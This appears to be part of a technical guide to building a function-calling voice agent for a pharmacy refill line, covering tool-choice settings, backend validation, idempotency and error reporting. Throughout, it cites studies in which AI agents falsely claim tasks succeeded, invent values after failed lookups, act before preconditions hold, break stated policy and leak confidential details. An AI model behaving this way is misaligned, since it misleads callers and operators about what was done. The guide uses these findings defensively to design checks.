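| A call or an ordinary reply | `auto` | `auto` | `AUTO` or `VALIDATED` | `auto` |
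| At least one call | `required` | `any` | `ANY` | `required` |
| A call to one named function | forced function | `tool` | `ANY` with one permitted name | named function |
| No call | `none` | `none` | `NONE` | `none` |

The settings differ in whether they also enforce the schema. Google guarantees that calls fit the schema under `ANY` and `VALIDATED`, and says that `VALIDATED` produces fewer malformed calls than `AUTO`. vLLM always enforces the schema for required and named calls, but under `auto` only if at least one function has strict mode enabled. In an earlier version of vLLM's *Tool Calling*, `auto` never enforced the schema, so designers need to check the documentation for the version they have installed.

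Anthropic's newest large models no longer accept forced calls. A request with `any` or `tool` returns an error on Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still accepts both. For the larger models, Anthropic recommends `auto` with strict mode and an instruction that names the function.

Where Anthropic does support forcing a call, the service writes the start of the model's reply so that it begins inside the call. The model therefore can't write a message or reason first. Anthropic says that omitting the message should not reduce performance. Losing the reasoning is more worrying, because Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning before each turn made their model much better at carrying out the right steps.

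Forcing a named function makes sense when the backend can determine that a function call is due but the model must supply the arguments, such as a name and date of birth from what the caller has just said. If the function takes no arguments, as with `identity_confirmed`, the backend may as well run it directly.

OpenAI has another setting, `allowed_tools`, that suits staged conversations. The backend can send the full set of functions on every request but let the model call only the current state's functions. Since the list never changes, OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier processing of it, which saves money. But the model still reads all the schemas, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy in Li and colleagues' test. With the prescription line's eight functions, the designer can easily compare this setup with sending only the current state's functions.

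Required calls can also fail in the serving software. In *tool_choice*, a bug report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user describes requests to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on vLLM that crashed or hung under `required`. According to the user, this happened because the grammar did not allow special tokens that the model normally writes. This is one user's account of one version, but a telephone line needs a time limit on each request anyway, because a request that hangs leaves the caller in silence.

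### A function for staying in the same state

Setting `required` prevents missed calls by making the model call a function on every turn, but it forces a false transition on any turn where none is due. Suppose the conversation is in the confirm state, and the caller asks, "Is that the small white tablet?" The model might give a probability of 0.97 to starting an ordinary sentence and 0.03 to starting a call. Under `required`, it can't start a sentence, so the probability of a call rises to 1. The model must then choose `submit_refill`, `change_prescription` or `finish_call`, which would place an order the caller hasn't agreed to, discard her choice or hang up on her.

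In the greet state, where `start_refill` is the only function, a caller who asks about Sunday opening hours would end up in an identity check.

The designer can fix this by adding a function that means "stay here":

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "stay_in_state",
  "description": "Answer the caller and stay in the current state. Use when the caller asks a question, hesitates or gives an unclear answer.",
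  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reply": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The words to say to the caller"
      }
    },
    "required": ["reply"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The reply is passed as an argument because a forced function call may leave no room for speech outside it. OpenAI can stream arguments as the model writes them, so speech could start before the function call is complete. With `stay_in_state` available, the model chooses between moving to another state and staying, instead of between several ways of moving. This choice is also recorded, so if the model calls `stay_in_state` after `check_identity` has returned a match, the backend can detect the conflict.

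The closest test of this idea suggests that small models don't choose the "stay" option often enough. Lee gave three Qwen3 models 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could handle and the same 200 requests with ten unsuitable tools. The correct answer to the second set was "None". In one condition the models wrote freely, and in another the software restricted them to the ten names or "None" on a single line. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from free writing to the restricted choice:

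| Model | "None" when no tool fits: English | Korean | Right tool when one fits: English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −29.5 | −0.5 | +17.0 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −26.5 | −24.5 | +11.2 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | −8.8 | +1.5 | +59.6 | +62.7 |

The restriction helped the models pick the right tool in every case, but it usually made them worse at declining, even though "None" was always available. Lee interprets this as a shift in the models' threshold toward naming a tool. To separate the effect of the list from the effect of a short answer, Lee ran another condition in which the models wrote freely but had to stop after one line. Compared with that condition, the list turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals. In 545 of those cases the one-line output had contained no readable answer, so the list made the output readable but there is little sign that it improved the models'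 judgement.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. A restricted list of names that included "None" raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool selection from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B's score for recognising when no tool was suitable fell from 83.6% to 60.9%.

Lee's prompt told the models to answer "None" when no tool applied, so a missing instruction does not explain the losses in that test. Neither experiment used a staged conversation, and the models were small. In English, larger models lost less in Lee's test, so a much larger model might lose little, but three sizes are too few to predict that. A designer who combines `required` with a stay function should test it on many turns that call for no change of stage, such as questions, hesitations and small talk. If the model changes stage too often on those turns, `auto` is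 the safer setting.

### Describing when to call and when not to

Under `auto`, whether the model makes the call depends mostly on the wording of the instructions and schemas. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each function, explaining what it does, when to use it, when not to, and what it doesn't return. OpenAI suggests an "intern test", which means checking whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model has. If the person would have questions, the answers belong in the prompt. Neither company publishes measurements with this advice.

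The description of `select_prescription` in the earlier schema had two sentences. A fuller version might be:

> Records which prescription the caller wants refilled and moves the conversation to confirmation, without placing the order. Call it as soon as the caller has identified one prescription on the list by name, purpose or position, even if they did so earlier in the conversation. Do not call it if the caller is only asking about a medicine, if the medicine is not on the list, or if two prescriptions fit the description.

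The second sentence addresses missed calls and the third addresses premature calls, which are calls made before their conditions are met. The last sentence should make the model less likely to announce an order at this point. Examples of difficult cases can help too, though OpenAI warns that they may make reasoning models perform worse.

Instructions about collecting information often conflict with instructions about reusing it. Suppose a caller begins, "This is Ana Ruiz, born on the third of May 1961, and I need my lisinopril." The instructions for verifying identity require the model to get the caller's name and date of birth, while the general instructions forbid asking for anything the caller has already said. Both instructions are reasonable, but given both, the model may either ask for the details again or call `check_identity` immediately, and its choice may vary between conversations.

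The designer can replace both with one conditional instruction: "If the caller has already given a name and a date of birth, call `check_identity` now. Otherwise, ask only for what is missing." This wording is consistent with Google's advice to tell the model to ask clarifying questions when needed and not to guess dates. An instruction to confirm every detail would undermine the conditional instruction by adding needless confirmation.

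The backend can often avoid the problem by requiring less from the model. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in arguments that the software already has. In the confirm state, the prescription line's backend already has the chosen prescription on record, so `submit_refill` needs no arguments and the model cannot pass the wrong id. OpenAI also recommends merging functions that always run in sequence, as the Pipecat version does by dropping `identity_confirmed`.

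Anthropic goes further and suggests grouping related operations into one function with an `action` argument. The confirm state could have a single function whose action is submit, change or finish. This shortens the list of functions, but the model still has to choose among the same three options, now by filling in an argument. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had less trouble choosing functions than filling in arguments, which is a weak reason to keep transitions separate. Separate functions also give each move its own description and log entry.

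OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and Google suggests a maximum of 10 to 20. The prescription line never offers more than four, even with a stay function, so the number of functions is unlikely to be its problem, though the same can't be said of large catalogues in long conversations. Function names can still matter in a short list. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, combining constrained decoding with schemas adapted to the model raised Qwen2.5-3B's score for identifying the right parameters from 16.2% to 26.7%. That score is still low, and the larger models in current use may be less sensitive to names.

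### Speech before and after a call

A model can speak and make a call in the same reply, as the raw text above shows. Anthropic says that Claude often comments on what it is doing before it calls a tool. This is useful on the telephone, because the caller hears "Let me check that for you" instead of silence while the backend looks something up. However, the backend has to handle both parts, and some formats don't allow them together. On vLLM, models that write calls as a Python list must not mix text and calls, because the parser has no agreed marker to separate them.

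Speech before a function call can also be wrong, even when the call is correct, because the model writes it under the old state's instructions and before the backend has checked anything. If the model says "Your refill is ordered" and then calls `submit_refill`, the caller hears that the order went through even if the pharmacy's system rejects it. The instructions for the confirm state should allow only a neutral phrase before the call, such as "One moment", and leave the outcome for the reply that follows the result. The designer can enforce this by having the backend hold back any speech that comes with a call to `submit_refill` and play a fixed phrase instead.

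A transition can also produce too much speech. The model may say "Great, let's find your prescription" before calling `identity_confirmed`, and then greet the caller again in the new state. Developers can use the new state's instructions to have the model continue without another greeting. For functions that need no spoken follow-up, Pipecat lets the code return a signal that keeps the system silent after the function call.

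## Checking a call before the state changes

A correctly formed call can still leave the records wrong. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The model looks up the booking and generates a reply confirming that the request was added, but the special requests field is still empty. Microsoft built ThinkingBox, a test environment for models that handle business tasks, to catch such failures.

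The test has 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance and two internal support desks, and each model attempts every task 20 times. A second model plays the user and gives details only when asked. A program then compares the database with the records a correct attempt would have left. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 models. The best, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts and got 241 of the 507 tasks right all 20 times. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* adds Claude Opus 5.5, which succeeded in 67.2% of its attempts and also got 241 tasks right every time.

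Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the model had called a function that changes records, its last tool result contained no explicit error, and its final message presented the job as done, so someone reading the transcript or call log would have had little reason to suspect a failure. The database differed from the expected one in 99% of the failures, which is nearly true by definition because 477 of the tasks are graded only on the records. In 78% of the failures a field held the wrong value, in 43% the model had made a change that the task didn't call for, and in 25% a required change was missing. The tasks are synthetic and each accepts only one final set of records, so failure rates in real use may differ.

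### The procedure

On the prescription line, the backend can run every call through eight steps before the caller hears anything about the outcome:

```python
def handle_call(text, visit, session):
    call = parse(text)                                     # 1
    if call is None:
        return reject(session, "could not read the call")
    if not fits_schema(call):                              # 2
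        return reject(session, "arguments do not fit the schema")

    key = make_key(session.id, visit, call.name, call.arguments)
    if has_result(key):
        return get_result(key)      # repeat of a finished call

    if (visit != session.visit
            or call.name not in permitted(session.state)): # 3
        return reject(session, "not permitted in this state")
    if not arguments_have_sources(call, session):          # 4
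        return reject(session, "a value has no known source")
    if not preconditions_hold(call, session):              # 5
        return reject(session, "a condition is not met")

    if not claim(key):                                     # 6
        return wait_for_result(key)

    with transaction():                                    # 7
        output = run(call, key)
        session.enter(next_state(session.state, call, output))
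        result = report(output, session.state)             # 8
        store_result(key, result)
    return result
```

The number `visit` goes up by one each time the conversation enters a state. The backend notes it when it sends a request to the model, so every call carries the number of the visit during which the model wrote it. This table shows what each step does on the prescription line:

| Step | A call it stops | A call it lets through |
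|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse | `select_prescription` with its arguments cut off after `rx` | The same call with complete arguments |
| 2. Check the schema | `check_identity` with a name but no date of birth | `check_identity` with both |
| 3. Check the state | `list_prescriptions` in verify identity | `list_prescriptions` in choose prescription |
| 4. Check the sources of the arguments | `check_identity` with a date of birth that the caller never gave | The same call after she has said the date |
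| 5. Check the preconditions | `select_prescription` for metformin when it has no refills left | `select_prescription` for lisinopril, which has two |
| 6. Check for duplicates | A second `submit_refill` for the order she has just placed | `submit_refill` after she has gone back and chosen metformin as well |
| 7. Commit data and state together | `select_prescription` when the database fails after storing the choice but before changing the state | The same call when both writes succeed |
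| 8. Report the result | `list_prescriptions` when the medicine names come back as "[REDACTED]" | `list_prescriptions` when it returns two readable names |

In the last row, the function has already run, so the backend stops the bad output from reaching the model as a success.

Constrained decoding prevents most of the errors that the first two steps catch, but the backend still needs those steps for calls that hit a token limit and for settings that don't enforce the schema. The state check is necessary even if the request leaves out every forbidden function, because the model may call one anyway. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a trading test that withheld the function `place_order` and then had the user ask to buy shares. xLAM-2-8b, a small model built for function calling, called the missing function with correct arguments. When the test restored the function on the next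 turn, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. The same pattern appeared in 92% of 78 audited failures by this model. Rejecting the first call in the backend would have prevented the duplicate.

Comparing visit numbers also catches a second `select_prescription` call in the same reply. The first call moves the conversation to `confirm`, so the second has an old visit number and the backend rejects it.

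### Where each argument came from

A schema can require a date of birth, but it can't check whether the user gave one. In a flight-booking task in *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), two of the methods compared led the model to call `verify_traveler_information` with invented passport data. The model didn't book the flight with either method.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, provide a useful vocabulary for this problem. They label every argument with its provenance, meaning the place its value came from. The value may come from the starting records, the result of an earlier call, an earlier message from the user, or something new that the user says on the current turn. A fifth label marks a fallback, used when the expected source turns out to be missing or unusable. A designer can turn these labels into rules for each argument:

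| Argument | Permitted source | Check in code |
|---|---|---|
| `name` in `check_identity` | The caller's words | Look for the name in the transcript, including spelled-out letters |
| `date_of_birth` in `check_identity` | The caller's words | Convert every date she has said to one format and look for a match |
| `prescription_id` in `select_prescription` | The latest result of `list_prescriptions` | Look up the id in that result |

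The rules have to specify where each value may come from, because a real value from the wrong place can be as harmful as an invented one. For example, an earlier lookup by telephone number might put a patient's date of birth into the context. The model could then copy that date into `check_identity`, and the backend would verify a caller who had never said it.

The check may reject a correct call if speech recognition garbles a name that the model has reconstructed correctly, and the model will then have to ask again. It can also accept a wrong value that has a proper source. If the caller says "the blood pressure one" and the model passes the id for metformin, the check succeeds because that id is on her list. The read-back in the confirm state gives her a chance to catch the error.

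Tian and colleagues used provenance to generate training data. Their results show that small models can be poor at tracking sources and can learn to do it better, but not how well a check on live calls would work. Their method builds a finite state machine from a set of functions, labels where the arguments along each path come from, and runs every call as it generates a conversation. Qwen3-4B scored 22.1% on the multi-turn part of BFCL before training and 30.4% after training on about 9,000 of these conversations. When trained on the same amount of data without provenance labels, it scored only 24.0%. The labels made the largest difference on tasks with long contexts, where the model scored 36.0% with them and 25.5% without them.

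Without the labels, nearly all the generated conversations still passed validation, but their calls no longer took any arguments from the results of calls on earlier turns. Training on such data gives a model little practice at carrying an id from one turn to another, which `select_prescription` requires.

### Preconditions in the records

A precondition is something that must be true before a call runs. In one ThinkingBox task, only the model is responsible for enforcing it. A customer asks for more time to pay a $210 insurance bill. The model looks up her history, which shows two extensions in the past 12 months, the maximum for her type of account, but it still grants a third. Every function runs without an error, and the model tells her the new due date.

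In another task, a traveller wants to change a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, according to Microsoft. In both tasks, the models had the policy in their instructions, but the functions accepted calls that broke it. A few lines of code in each function could have checked the request against the record and refused it.

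On the prescription line, the backend can read most preconditions directly from the state table. The caller's agreement to an order is harder to check, because it depends on what she says. Code can at least require that the backend read the order back after storing the choice, and that the caller spoke after that. This stops the model from choosing a medicine and ordering it in the same turn, but it doesn't prove that she said yes.

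Records can also change between the check and the write. The caller might use the last refill through the pharmacy's app while she is on the phone. The backend should therefore test the condition again inside the transaction, a group of database writes that either all succeed or all have no effect. The transaction also keeps the stored choice and the state consistent. Without it, a crash between the two writes could leave the conversation in the confirm state with no medicine stored.

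### Calls that run twice

A transaction covers only the backend's own database, but `submit_refill` may have to send the order to another company's pharmacy system. Suppose that system places the order but responds after the backend's request has timed out. The backend can't determine whether the order exists, so sending the request again may give the caller two orders, and giving up may leave her with none.

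The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. A system that supports these keys carries out the action once and returns the original result for any repeat. The key must stay the same across retries but change when the caller wants a new action. In Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026), an engineer who builds agents at Amazon Advertising recommends building the key from the step, the function, the arguments and an identifier for this run of the step. On the prescription line, the session and visit numbers serve as that identifier.

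The visit number matters if the caller changes her mind twice. She picks lisinopril, goes back, considers metformin and picks lisinopril again. If the key held only the session, function and arguments, the backend would treat her second choice as a repeat. It would return the old result, which gives the state as confirm, but the conversation would stay in the choose prescription state.

The procedure looks for a stored result before it checks the state and the preconditions because the first execution may have changed both. After `select_prescription` moves the conversation to the confirm state, a repeat of that call would fail the state check. After `submit_refill` uses the last refill, a repeat would fail the precondition. In both cases, the model would receive a rejection for a call that had already succeeded.

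Two copies of a call can also arrive at almost the same time, before either has a result. The backend therefore claims the key with a conditional write, which succeeds for only one copy, and the other waits for that copy's result. If the action definitely fails, the backend should release the claim so that a later attempt can run. Functions that only read, such as `check_identity`, don't need a key. Reusing a stored result from `check_identity` could do harm, because a caller who repeats the same wrong details would never reach three failed checks.

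Some outside systems don't accept keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that waits briefly after a timeout, then checks the records for the intended change. If the change is there, the wrapper reports success. If it isn't, the wrapper sends the request again, and if the records are inconclusive, it waits and checks again. The check has to cover every field that matters, because an order may exist without a quantity.

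Their wrapper also sends a key where it can, built from the agent, the action, the contents and a time window. This is weaker than a key with a run identifier, because a retry that falls into the next time window gets a new key, and a genuine second order with the same contents in the same window gets the same key as the first and looks like a repeat.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) proves that checking the records before resending a request cannot prevent every duplicate. After a timeout, the original request may be lost, or it may be delayed and take effect later. Until it takes effect, the records look the same in both cases. A system that reliably finishes the task when the request is lost must resend it at some point. If the original was only delayed and still hasn't taken effect by then, the same behaviour produces a duplicate.

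Jiapeng Li also measured how often this happens, using nine models and simulated services for payments, email and similar tasks. When only the acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models read the records first and created a duplicate in 0.5% of cases. When the first request was still on its way, they created a duplicate in 56% of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, there was a duplicate in 74% of cases, and the models received no error indicating a problem.

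Waiting before checking helps only when the delay is short and has a known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to the right outcome in 99% of cases. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour did so in 84%, and neither wait is practical with a caller on the line.

Letting every write accept a key reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% across the experiment. In the tests with delayed requests, the models sent a retry with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key and from two retries where the model made up a new one. The backend should therefore create and handle the key without involving the model.

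If the pharmacy's system doesn't accept a key and doesn't respond, the backend should report the order as uncertain and keep the conversation in the confirm state. The model can then tell the caller that the pharmacy will check.

### Telling the model what happened

The model knows the outcome only from the result it receives. For a rejected call, the result should give the reason and name the state the conversation is still in:

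```json
{
  "call_id": "call_21",
  "output": {
    "status": "rejected",
    "reason": "metformin has no refills left",
    "state": "choose prescription",
    "available": ["lisinopril 10 mg"]
  }
}
```

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of a failure report affects whether a model reports the failure honestly. They wrote 1,024 questions about invented records, such as an account balance or a patient's blood test, that a model could answer only by calling a function. The software forced the model to make the call and then always returned something unusable. Two of the eight kinds of failure had an error status. The other six had the status "ok" with a value that was missing, redacted, corrupted, out of date or otherwise useless. A larger model judged whether each answer reported the failure honestly. The main analysis used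 the 688 questions that clearly fell within the function's stated purpose.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model in the study, gave dishonest answers in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the system prompt. Most of these answers stated a value that the function had not returned, and a few gave a false reason for refusing. The rate was 14.1% with an ordinary deployment prompt and highest with the prompt supplied by CrewAI, a framework for building agents.

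The status field made the greatest difference. Under the deployment prompt, the model never answered dishonestly when the result had an error status, but it answered dishonestly 45% of the time when the result had an "ok" status and the value was redacted. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting silent failures into explicit ones before they reach the model, though they did not test this. The last step of the procedure does this by having the backend send the model an error if, for example, `list_prescriptions` returns "[REDACTED]" instead of a medicine.

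They tested a remedy in the prompt, which they describe as a single sentence. Before answering, the model must write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and the instruction lists the situations that count as failure. This reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Instructions to verify the result, without a named way to report failure, left the rate between 4.5% and 6.5%. Code can also search for the status to detect reported failures. On the prescription line, the backend would have to remove the status before the text reaches the speech software.

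The main model dates from 2025, and the judge is from the same model family. Three other models also fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under a neutral one, and an instruction to verify the result reduced fabrication in all of them. The finding that models report explicit errors honestly may not extend from lookups to actions. In one ThinkingBox task, an employee with read-only access to an admin tool asks for write access. The function returns an explicit error saying that he already has access, but the model tells him that it has updated his access.

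That error message may have contributed, since "already has access" sounds as if the goal has been met. The result would be harder to misread if it also included the current record, "access is still read-only". Li, Ko and colleagues attribute 80% of failures, averaged across models, to the model not recovering from errors, unmet conditions or empty lookups. A rejection should therefore include what the model can do next, as the `available` field does in the example above.

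### Catching a call that never came

All eight steps begin with a call, so they can't catch a call the model fails to make. One ThinkingBox model found a customer's ticket about a missing parcel, described its status accurately and said goodbye. The company's policy required the model to put the ticket on hold, but it never tried to, so checking its calls could not have helped.

The backend needs a second check that runs after every turn, whether or not the model made a call. It compares the state's exit condition with the records and with what the reply tells the caller:

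| State and records | The model's reply | Likely fault | What the backend does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity, and `check_identity` has returned a match | "You're verified. Which prescription do you need?" | Missed `identity_confirmed` | Makes the transition in code |
| Choose prescription, with no choice on record | "That's lisinopril. Shall I order it?" | Missed `select_prescription` | Prompts the model again and names the function |
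| Confirm, with no order on record | "Your refill is on its way." | Missed `submit_refill`, or a rejection that the model ignored | Holds back the reply and prompts the model again |
| Any state | Empty or cut off | A fault in generation | Sends the same request again |
| Choose prescription, with no choice on record | "Lisinopril is the one for blood pressure. Would you like that one?" | None | Plays the reply |

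Code should make the transition only when the records show both that the current state is finished and which state comes next. Code can make the transition after matching a caller's identity because only one state can follow. It should not move to the end state just because an order is on record, since the caller may want a second medicine and would be cut off. After making a transition in code, the backend should also add a message to the history that names the new state. Otherwise, nothing in the model's context will show that the state changed.

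When the missing call needs an argument or depends on what the caller meant, the model has to make the call. The backend can add an instruction such as "The caller has chosen a medicine, but no choice is on record. Call `select_prescription` if her choice is clear." The instruction needs the condition "if her choice is clear" because the backend may have misread the reply. Any resulting call goes through the same eight steps.

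The software in Jiapeng Li's experiment prompts the model again after any turn without a function call and stops after three such turns. This works when a model is completing a task alone. On the telephone, many turns properly end without a function call, so the backend should prompt again only when the records or the reply suggest a fault. One retry is a sensible limit because Daily's target of 1.5 seconds leaves little time for more. If the retry fails, the backend can ask the caller a fixed question or transfer her to a person.

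To compare a reply with the records, the system must first recognise that the reply makes a claim. In the confirm state, a short list of phrases such as "is on its way" will catch many false claims. A small model can catch more if it only has to classify whether the reply tells the caller that an order exists. Code then looks for the order in the records. Asking a model to judge from the transcript whether the whole task succeeded is much less reliable. According to Sethi and colleagues, Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that no such judge scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims of success, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

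A designer might instead ask the conversing model to end each reply with a tag giving its current status. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes an early trial on 22 model endpoints, in which the models had to add a tag to every message after a tool call. Most failures were missing tags, and they were concentrated in the middle of tasks, while the model was waiting for the user. A staged conversation spends most of its time at such points. The backend can treat a missing tag as a reason to look more closely, but it shouldn't treat an "in progress" tag as proof that no call was due.

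The check is weakest in the greet state. If the caller asks for a refill and the model chats about the weather instead, no record changes and the reply contains no false claim. The caller's request is the only sign that the model should have called `start_refill`. The backend could pass her last message to a separate judge on every turn, or only after two or three turns in greet without a transition. The second option needs fewer judge calls, but the caller may have to ask more than once.

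## How calls go wrong and how each failure shows

When a conversation goes wrong, the backend's logs hold the function calls, their results, the state changes and the model's replies. With these, a designer can sort most failures into eight kinds. Here is an example of each from the prescription line:

| Failure | Example | Trace in the logs | What the caller notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed call | She picks lisinopril, and the model discusses it without calling `select_prescription` | No call, and the state stays the same although its exit condition is met | A question she has already answered, or nothing at first |
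| Premature call | `submit_refill` before she has agreed | A call that comes before the event it depends on | An order she was still considering |
| Wrong function | She says "no, not that one", and the model calls `finish_call` | A valid, permitted call, then an objection or a hang-up | The line says goodbye |
| Wrong or invented argument | `check_identity` with 5 March when she said 3 May | A value with no source, or one from the wrong source | The line can't find her record |
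| Repeated call | Two `submit_refill` calls for one order | The same function and arguments twice in one visit to a state | Silence, or two packets of tablets |
| Unrequested extra call | She asks about changing her pickup time, and the model calls `change_prescription` | A valid call that nothing in her words asked for | Her choice disappears |
| Malformed call, or a call written as ordinary text | The call to `select_prescription` ends up in the spoken reply | A parsing error, or a function name in the message text | Brackets and underscores read aloud, or silence |
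| False success | "Your refill is on its way", with no order on record | A reply that reports a change the records lack | Nothing, until she gets to the pharmacy |

Researchers' lists of errors overlap with this one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, gives the seven error types from the ToolScan benchmark: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, invalid formatting, and wrong argument names, types or values. ToolScan's list omits premature calls and false success. A list for staged conversations needs both, because the steps have an order and the caller hears the model's account of what happened.

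One error often causes another. If the model calls `check_identity` before the caller has given her date of birth, the log will also show a missing or invented argument. *ToolCritic* (2025), which describes a system for detecting tool errors in dialogue, labels only the primary error in such a turn. Designers can count failures the same way. In this example, the primary error is the premature call, and a better description of the `date_of_birth` argument would not fix it.

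### Missed calls

Rewording a request can stop a model from making a call. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants in several styles and checked that each version still asked for the same thing. On 90 email tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra made no function call on 0.4% of tasks in their original wording and on 12.2% in formal wording. Its accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points from 90.7%, so the tasks without a call could account for nearly all of the loss. The model did less work in general, and its unwanted changes to the records also fell, from 8.9% of tasks to 4.8%.

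Indirect wording, in which the user hints at a need, lowered accuracy by 10.7 points but raised the share of tasks with no call only to 1.5%. The model usually still made calls, but they matched the required ones less well and left the records in the wrong state.

Chen and colleagues analysed the grammar of the requests and suggest that the models did worse when the request was less explicit. Formal versions usually kept the verb that named the action but often moved it into a subordinate clause, while indirect versions often dropped it. On the prescription line, a formal caller might say, "I would be most grateful if you could arrange for my lisinopril to be refilled", and an indirect caller might say, "I'm down to my last two tablets." If the model replies to either with sympathy but doesn't call `start_refill`, the log contains an ordinary reply in the greet state and no error.

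On a second benchmark, formal wording lowered the success rates of two OpenAI models by 14 and 17 points, but the drop of 3.5 points for Kimi K2.6 was within the range of chance. Indirect wording lowered the success rates of all three models. Casual wording, which is closer to how people talk on the telephone, had no significant effect on any of them. Chen and colleagues used only written requests and tested no remedy. A designer could add a few examples of indirect requests to the description of `start_refill` and then test the greet state with several wordings of each request.

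A model may also make some of the calls that a request needs and omit the rest. In a case from *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), a user asks a model to record several tax documents, and it makes calls for all but the last two. Similarly, if a caller asks the pharmacy for lisinopril and metformin, the model might order only the lisinopril and say goodbye. The log would look normal because it would contain a correct function call and an order. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark of function calling, counts a request as successful only if the model makes every required call with correct arguments. The pharmacy can apply that rule by comparing the medicines the caller named with the orders on record.

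Prompting the model again after a missed call doesn't always help. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* tested a retry that removed the reply that lacked a call, added a summary of the calls already carried out and ran the model again. On the same type of task, this raised accuracy by up to 11.5 points for one family of models and lowered it by up to 21 for another. The retry followed every turn without a call, much more often than the prescription line would use one, but a designer should still test retries on the model the line will use.

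### Needless confirmation

Sometimes the model delays a call to ask for information it already has. In an example from Daily's benchmark, a user who has already given her name says she would like to vote for a conference session on vibe coding. The model has everything it needs for the call, but it tells her it needs her name to submit the vote and asks, "Is it still Jennifer Smith?"

Daily traces this to two instructions in the prompt. The first is to collect all the required parameters from the user before calling a function, with the example of asking for a name and a dietary preference. The second is to use information the user has already provided. Most people would combine the two and ask only for what is missing, but the first makes no exception for known values, so a model that applies it literally will ask for the name again. Daily reports that many models treat the instructions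 as conflicting, while the smartest ones have no trouble with them. A single conditional instruction, like the one suggested earlier for `check_identity`, removes the apparent conflict. Daily expects weaker models to keep making this kind of error in other situations, because no prompt can cover every path a conversation might take.

Daily's judging rules count the needless question as a tool error because the model asked it instead of making the expected call. A model also fails if it asks "Does that work?" and then acts without waiting for an answer. The prescription line needs both rules, because the model should call `check_identity` as soon as it has a name and date of birth but must wait for a yes before it calls `submit_refill`. In the logs, a needless confirmation appears as a turn with no call where the model asks a question whose answer is already in the history.

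### Premature calls

In *CostBench* (2025), a test of planning with tools, the most common failed calls were those made before their inputs were available, even though the prompt explained the correct order. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in newer systems, using 656 synthetic cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In one case, a model may refund a charge only after establishing that the charge is a duplicate and still eligible. A program tracked which facts about the right record the model had seen before it acted.

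The tests covered five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs a model and its tools). In tasks that called for one action, the models acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they tried to act. Claude Opus 5 did so in 39% of such runs in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46% in Codex. When the models waited until the evidence was complete, nine of the ten model-harness combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. Timing was therefore a bigger problem than carrying out the action. The early-action rates overstate the harm, because an action counted as premature if the model hadn't checked the records, even when the records would have permitted it.

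Lin and colleagues then tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash on 43 cases with one decisive record made unavailable. The models acted less often than before but still acted in about half of the runs, usually after querying the affected tool. A warning in the system prompt that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. Surprisingly, the models acted much less often when the requester told them that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory, in 6, 10 and 6 cases, down from 23, 20 and 23. Since neither the missing record nor the warning reliably stopped these models, the backend should check the preconditions itself.

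Callers can also push a model into skipping a step. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents on a bank's card-support line. Simulated callers took each agent through 100 scenarios three times, for a total of 3,300 phone calls. The agents could use five tools connected to a real database, and they handled 63% of the phone calls correctly.

The bank's procedure required an agent to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. The agents followed this procedure in only 1 of 33 phone calls when the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, and in 13 of 33 when an impatient caller tried to skip the offer. The conversations stayed fluent, so only the sequence of events showed that a step was missing. On the prescription line, a caller in a hurry might say "yes, yes, just send it" before the model has named the medicine. The read-back check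 described earlier would stop that order.

The agents passed all 33 phone calls in which the caller tried to bypass the identity check by claiming a branch manager's authority. But when callers probed for which detail was wrong, the agents kept it confidential in only 13 of 33 calls. In the other 20, the agent revealed the detail in its speech, and no function call was at fault. When `check_identity` fails, the backend should therefore tell the model only that there was no match, not which field was wrong.

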